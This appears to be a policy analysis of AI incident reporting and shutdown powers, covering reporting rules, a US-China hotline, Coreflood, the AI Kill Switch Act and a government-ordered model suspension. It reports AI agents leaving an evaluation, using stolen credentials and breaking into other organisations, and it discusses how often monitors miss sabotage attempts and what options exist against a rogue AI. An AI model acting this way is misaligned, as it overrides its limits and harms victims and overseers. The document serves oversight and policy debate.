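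The lack of a legal duty to notify victims therefore did no harm in July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, and Anthropic had also notified the affected organisations it knew of when it discovered the espionage campaign of 2025. The lack of a duty would matter if a developer knew whom its agents had attacked and had a reason to keep quiet, for instance because the victim hadn't noticed.

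The forum wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly, leave near misses to voluntary channels, and set deadlines long enough for a proper analysis. It argues that a regulator that receives too many minor reports will miss the serious ones, and that a company forced to explain an incident within days will guess. Both points are reasonable, but the forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so the advice would also spare them work and embarrassment. The argument for longer deadlines applies mainly to the final explanation. A developer can report within a day that its agents reached an outside network and that it doesn't yet know why, which would be enough for the authority to start warning people.

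The forum is more convincing when it warns that a reporting system is useless without people who can act on the reports. A state emergency office that gets a call about agents on a cloud network needs someone who understands the call. New York may be building some of that expertise at its new AI research centre at Binghamton. Daws (2026) reported in November, in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, that the centre will independently test the most capable systems.

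### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Agents would spread across national borders, beyond the reach of any one country's reporting rules. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel between the American and Chinese governments in place before an emergency, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to create one.

At a summit in Beijing that May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would set up a protocol for keeping the most powerful AI models out of the hands of criminals and terrorists. Before the presidents met again in Washington in September, officials considered a hotline for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Fei argued for using the hotline against AI-driven worms, because ordinary worms had already harmed both countries. WannaCry affected about 18,000 Chinese internet addresses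 and disrupted universities and energy systems, and it caused significant trouble at two large American hospital groups. NotPetya spread back into Russia, whose military had released it.

The White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in nearly the same words, but wrote "AI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The governments also created a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. According to ABC News, they also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. The channel was one of the few concrete results of the summit, which Naharnet's *China, US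 to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called "short on breakthroughs".

The published commitment is a single sentence that doesn't define an incident, name the offices that would answer, or specify what either side must disclose. The channel's usefulness will depend on those details, as ICANN's outdated contact list showed during Conficker. The two presidents may also disagree about when to use it. Naharnet notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

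Suppose the channel had existed in July, and agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. On 14 July a Chinese official asks whether the attack is American. The American official checks with the intelligence agencies and the military, and truthfully answers that it isn't a government operation. If the Chinese official then asks whether it comes from an American company, the American official has to say that nobody knows, because OpenAI itself didn't know for another week. The Chinese official would have good reason to think this was a lie.

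A hotline can't make a denial believable, so it may be more useful for practical requests that don't depend on trust. An official could pass on a list of network addresses in the other country that are sending attacks, and the other side could inspect the machines at those addresses without admitting anything. This exchange would be worth rehearsing with two teams of officials who have to decide what to leave out of the first message.

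### Why organisations hold back

The forum says companies are reluctant to share because they fear that a regulator will punish them, a competitor will benefit, or somebody will sue. An incident involving agents makes each of these fears worse. The company that knows the most may be the one responsible. Its evidence may describe a model it hasn't announced, as some of OpenAI's did in July. The victim's logs may also contain passwords and customers' data that the victim can't safely send to anyone.

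Most of the proposed remedies try to protect those who share information from the consequences of sharing it. The forum wants clearer legal protection for companies that share, and it doesn't want telling other companies about a problem to automatically trigger a duty to report it to the government. Otherwise, it argues, companies will tell one another less. It points to aviation and nuclear power as industries that have solved similar problems. American pilots, for example, send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the aviation regulator.

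Companies could use the confidential channel to keep serious incidents from regulators. Aviation avoids this because confidential reports don't replace the duty to report accidents, which investigators learn about separately. But plane crashes are hard to hide. If a developer's agents break into another company and leave again, the developer might be the only one who ever knows. A voluntary channel for near misses therefore needs to be accompanied by a firm duty to report incidents that go further.

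Trade secrets look like the easiest obstacle, since the details responders need first are rarely commercially valuable. OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their investigations without revealing how their models or defences worked. Distrust is harder to remove with a contract, and responders have often relied on people they already knew, as the Conficker volunteers did. Personal contacts work well, but they can be lost when someone changes jobs or is unavailable when needed, so the forum also recommends deciding in advance who will receive each kind of information and act on it.

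## Who can order a shutdown, and of what?

A warning helps only if the person who receives it is allowed to stop something. A shutdown could cover anything from one test run to part of the internet. Larger shutdowns cut off services for more people who have nothing to do with the agents.

| What stops | Who can order it today | On what basis | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | The AI developer's staff | The company's own rules | Researchers waiting for results |
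| One customer's account | The provider | Its terms of service | People who use that customer's products |
| One model | The developer, and sometimes a government | Ownership; export controls in the US; the AI Act in the EU | Every customer of the model |
| A data centre | Its operator, or a court for particular machines | Contracts; warrants | Other customers with machines there |
| Part of the internet | Network operators, or a government in an emergency | Contracts; communications law | Everyone connected through it, including responders |

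### One run

On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a run, and outsiders still don't know whether they had the authority to stop it. The company's newer rules, described in its technical report, are clearer: people paged for a severe alert can end the experiment themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the 30-minute rule for pausing activity applies to training runs as well as evaluations. The alert itself may take another 30 minutes to go out, so agents could continue for an hour after a monitor detected something worrying, even if everyone followed the rules.

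OpenAI also has two senior safety bodies. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. The report describes both as reviewing the repairs but describes no role for either in stopping a run. That is sensible, since a board committee is hard to convene at short notice. But in August OpenAI was still working out who may approve a restart, the decision that went wrong in early July.

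OpenAI wants software to take over some shutdowns. It told two members of Congress in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). One of the two, Greg Casar, complained that the letter came without the log of the hack they had requested. In its blog post of 26 August, OpenAI gives the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Another planned tool would halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. In July, responders did not block all ExploitGym runs until the day after the alert.

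Automatic shutdown is easiest to justify for a single run, because a false alarm causes some delay and staff can restart the run. But it can stop only what a monitor detects. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* cites a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic put 40 specially designed simulated attacks through ten monitoring trials. The monitor never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. It caught the other 12 in some trials but not others, so on average it caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks per trial. Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage and has done less to automate shutdowns, which seems the right order given these results.

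Companies that use agents but don't develop them can buy a shutdown tool. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is presumably true only for credentials the tool controls, and OpenAI's agents used credentials they had taken from other organisations.

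After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused work on unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. These pauses gave staff time for repairs, at the companies' own expense. They would not have stopped agents already running in an evaluation or on somebody else's machines.

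### One customer's account

A provider can usually close an account under its terms of service without asking a court, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign. This is the most precise measure available against criminals who use a commercial model, because everyone else keeps their access.

Suspending a cloud account to stop AI agents can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base. Modal could have stopped them by suspending the customer's account, but that would have stopped the customer's own work too. An account may also belong to a company whose product thousands of people use. The provider can't see those people and may not know that it is cutting them off.

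### One model

A developer can withdraw its own model at any time, though it has to find every version first. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could also bring about a withdrawal.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export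 controls against a particular frontier model.

The order applied to only some users, but all of them lost access because Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality. The suspension also affected people who had not chosen to use Fable. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for sales platforms, coding tools and customer services that called the models automatically, particularly any that switched to the newest model by themselves, and to check whether suppliers were still sending requests to a suspended model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but customers might have to repeat their own checks before switching to one.

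The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because neither side published a full account of the method. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how the dispute ended. The government first let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the company announced that the controls had been relaxed. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks.

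The American government can use export controls to get a commercial model switched off within hours. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping what it is doing. An order barring foreigners from OpenAI's research model would not have ended the ExploitGym run, because the model was working for OpenAI itself.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments of its own. This process would suit a model that had proved dangerous over several weeks better than agents spreading overnight. Withdrawing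 an open model from the market would also leave in place the copies people had already downloaded.

### Data centres and hijacked computers

The operator of a data centre can disconnect one customer or, in an extreme case, all customers. A court can order the seizure of particular machines. Shutting down a whole data centre because of AI agents would be new, and American officials would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general statutes govern it (Roll Call, 2026).

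Some researchers want to build shutdown authority into the hardware. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. By withdrawing licences, the issuer could stop agents in a data centre whose operator refused to help. Today's versions of the technology would need much better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to AI chips would have to agree to build licensing into all of them. Licensing would not affect small models on ordinary household devices. An official who cancelled the wrong licences could also stop a great deal of legitimate work at once.

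Ordering a shutdown is even harder when the computers are hijacked, because they belong to thousands of people and no contract gives anyone the right to switch them off. American authorities dealt with this problem in April 2011 by going to court over a botnet called Coreflood.

Coreflood recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. According to the Department of Justice, it had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. The department sued 13 unknown people for fraud and illegal interception, and obtained warrants for 29 domain names and the servers that controlled the botnet. It also persuaded a federal court in Connecticut to issue a temporary restraining order that let the government respond to the infected computers in the criminals' place.

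The government needed that order because seizing the servers would not have been enough: an infected computer that got no reply kept collecting passwords. Officials therefore set up substitute servers, which answered requests for instructions from infected computers in the United States with a command that temporarily stopped Coreflood from running. This kept the criminals from installing new versions and gave security companies time to update their removal tools.

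eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data* pointed out that the order did not require permission from the owners of the infected computers. Officials worked with internet providers to identify and inform the owners, who could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood. The Justice Department said the authorities would never look at what was stored on the computers. The court later extended the arrangement with a preliminary injunction, and the department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reported a large fall in the number of infected machines.

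The Coreflood case shows that a court can give a government the permission that the Conficker volunteers lacked. But permission would not have been enough against Conficker, which accepted only signed commands. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explained that Coreflood was an old botnet without that protection.

In December 2023 the FBI used warrants from a federal court in Texas to delete software that Chinese state hackers had placed on hundreds of American routers in homes and small offices. It also blocked the routers' connection to the botnet, but restarting a router removed the block, and the router could then become infected again.

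Orders like these might be useful against agents on household devices, but they have limits. An agent that carries its own model may never contact a server for instructions, so officials would have no request to answer. The Coreflood order covered only computers in the United States. In the lawsuit, the government accused people of fraud, and if nobody had intended the agents to spread, it might have nobody to sue. It could still ask for a warrant, which doesn't require a defendant.

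### Part of the internet

Nobody can switch off the whole internet from one place. Each network operator can disconnect its own customers or refuse traffic from other networks, and registries can block domain names, as they did against the Conficker worm.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the main American emergency power over communications. It allows the president to close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency. To close facilities for communication by wire, the president has to proclaim a state or threat of war. Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs, and lawyers disagree about how far the section applies to the internet.

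If it does apply, the president's power over cables could depend on who is behind the agents, which officials may not know for weeks. An accident at an American company would hardly count as a threat of war, however much damage the agents did. A president who guessed that a foreign government was responsible might gain the legal power to disconnect networks, but would have to accuse that government to use it.

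Even with clear authority to order a shutdown, officials would need to know what to disconnect. In the Robot Insurgency exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, participants wanted to shut down only some systems but could not say which ones.

Michael Vermeer of RAND has examined what might remain if everything else failed. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He chose three measures that a government could, in principle, take quickly and without help:

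- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would require a nuclear explosion. It would destroy equipment that people's lives depend on, and might provoke nuclear retaliation.
- A global internet shutdown would be nearly impossible to complete, because the network is spread over so many operators. The economic damage would be devastating.
- Specialised AI built to fight the rogue system might not work, and could do serious damage of its own.

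Vermeer found none of the three options reliable, though he calls his examination preliminary. They are poor substitutes for preparation, and no existing procedure settles who has the authority to order them. A program that hunted agents from machine to machine would have to enter other people's computers in many countries, and a court such as the one in Connecticut could authorise entry to only a small share of those computers.

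### What the proposals would change

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a shutdown authority for AI. They introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, but the draft is dated 13 July, so work on it had begun earlier. Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), on his website.

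The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users' access to it, or suspend a single account. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order a company to do any of these things, in proportion to the danger. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which CISA would then verify. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

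The bill may not have covered the July intrusion. It applies only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test. The government could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but a company's lawyers could dispute this, perhaps while the agents were still running.

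The bill would not help much against small models that copy themselves. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those limits exempt small businesses, but also the cheap open models that Anthropic expects to spread on household devices.

For large companies, by contrast, the triggers are very broad. One requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but another requires only that a model conceal "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism, with no minimum harm. A coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor might qualify. The secretary would then have to choose a proportionate response, so the limits on the power would depend heavily on how officials and courts interpreted "proportionate."

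The bill was still pending in the House in September, when the administration chose a different approach. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls to keep their models from hacking into systems, enough authority for the staff who oversee this, outside evaluations, and a board committee to review progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one announced a way to enforce it.

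The accord's promise about staff is the useful part for incidents. If a company reads it as letting an engineer stop a run without waiting for a manager, it could matter more than any federal power, because that engineer will usually know about the incident first. Duball does not say whether the accord requires companies to give engineers this authority.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model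 helps build the next one.

People often discuss these measures together, but they would stop different things:

| Measure | Status | Who could stop what | Would it help during an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending in the House in September | The government: a model, or access to it | Yes, if the incident is covered and a company can carry out the order |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies: their own models | Only through whatever controls each company adopts |
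| Anthropic's draft bill | The company has promised changes | The government, with a court's agreement: a model | Perhaps, if the court acts quickly |
| Amodei's plan | A proposal | The government: risky training | Hardly, since it would act before a model is in use |

An older promise, made by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, has a similar limit. Fortune (2024) describes it as a policy of halting development of their most advanced models. Reporters called it a kill switch, but it did not cover agents that had already escaped control.

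### Should the authority exist in advance?

The events of June weaken a good argument against creating a shutdown power, that a government might abuse it, because the government already had a power it could use in this way. There was no published standard, written explanation or set procedure for appeal. Anthropic objected to the order on those grounds, while repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

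Abuse is plausible. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The June order may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but outsiders have no published criteria to check it against. Bove writes that Anthropic now faces the risk of the government turning its models off "whenever it sees fit". The AI Kill Switch Act would not remove that risk, because it would add a new power with rules but leave the export controls as they are.

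Others worry more about needless harm. *AI Safety Shouldn't Mean Hitting the Kill Switch*, an opinion article from the technology site DevX, points out that the June shutdown took tools away from network defenders while comparable models stayed online for attackers. It recommends narrow restrictions with time limits. That is good advice, but the June order was itself narrower than the shutdown it caused. A limited order can still cause a broad shutdown if the provider can't switch off the restricted parts separately, and few customers know whether their provider can. If reports relayed by DevX are correct, officials had already tried a milder step by asking Anthropic to fix the problem or pause the model, and the company declined.

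An exercise could use the June letter almost unchanged. At 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, the facilitator would tell a security team that the model it uses to read its alerts has become unavailable and that nobody knows for how long. A team without a substitute would learn how much of its response plan depends on a single supplier.

The proposals also differ on when a judge should get involved. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government orders a shutdown and the company can appeal afterwards. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, the secretary has five days to answer, and the order stays in force meanwhile. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the government had to reply, unless a court intervened sooner. Under Anthropic's draft, the case would go to court before a shutdown. If agents were doubling every three days, they would multiply about fivefold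 during a week in court.

Whether a hearing should come before or after a shutdown depends on the case. A court hearing before the release of a new model delays the company somewhat but gives it a fair chance to answer. When agents are already spreading, acting first is easier to defend, provided that the order is small enough to reverse. Suspending one account by mistake for a week is a nuisance, but suspending a model with hundreds of millions of users could disrupt hospitals and banks, among others. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring CISA, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

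The bill provides no way to end an order except the company's appeal. It sets no expiry date and no test that a model must pass before the company can switch it back on. The June order ended after two weeks of negotiation, in which the government obtained promises about both the model it had stopped and future ones. In the Coreflood case, the first order was temporary, and the government had to go back to the judge for permission to continue.
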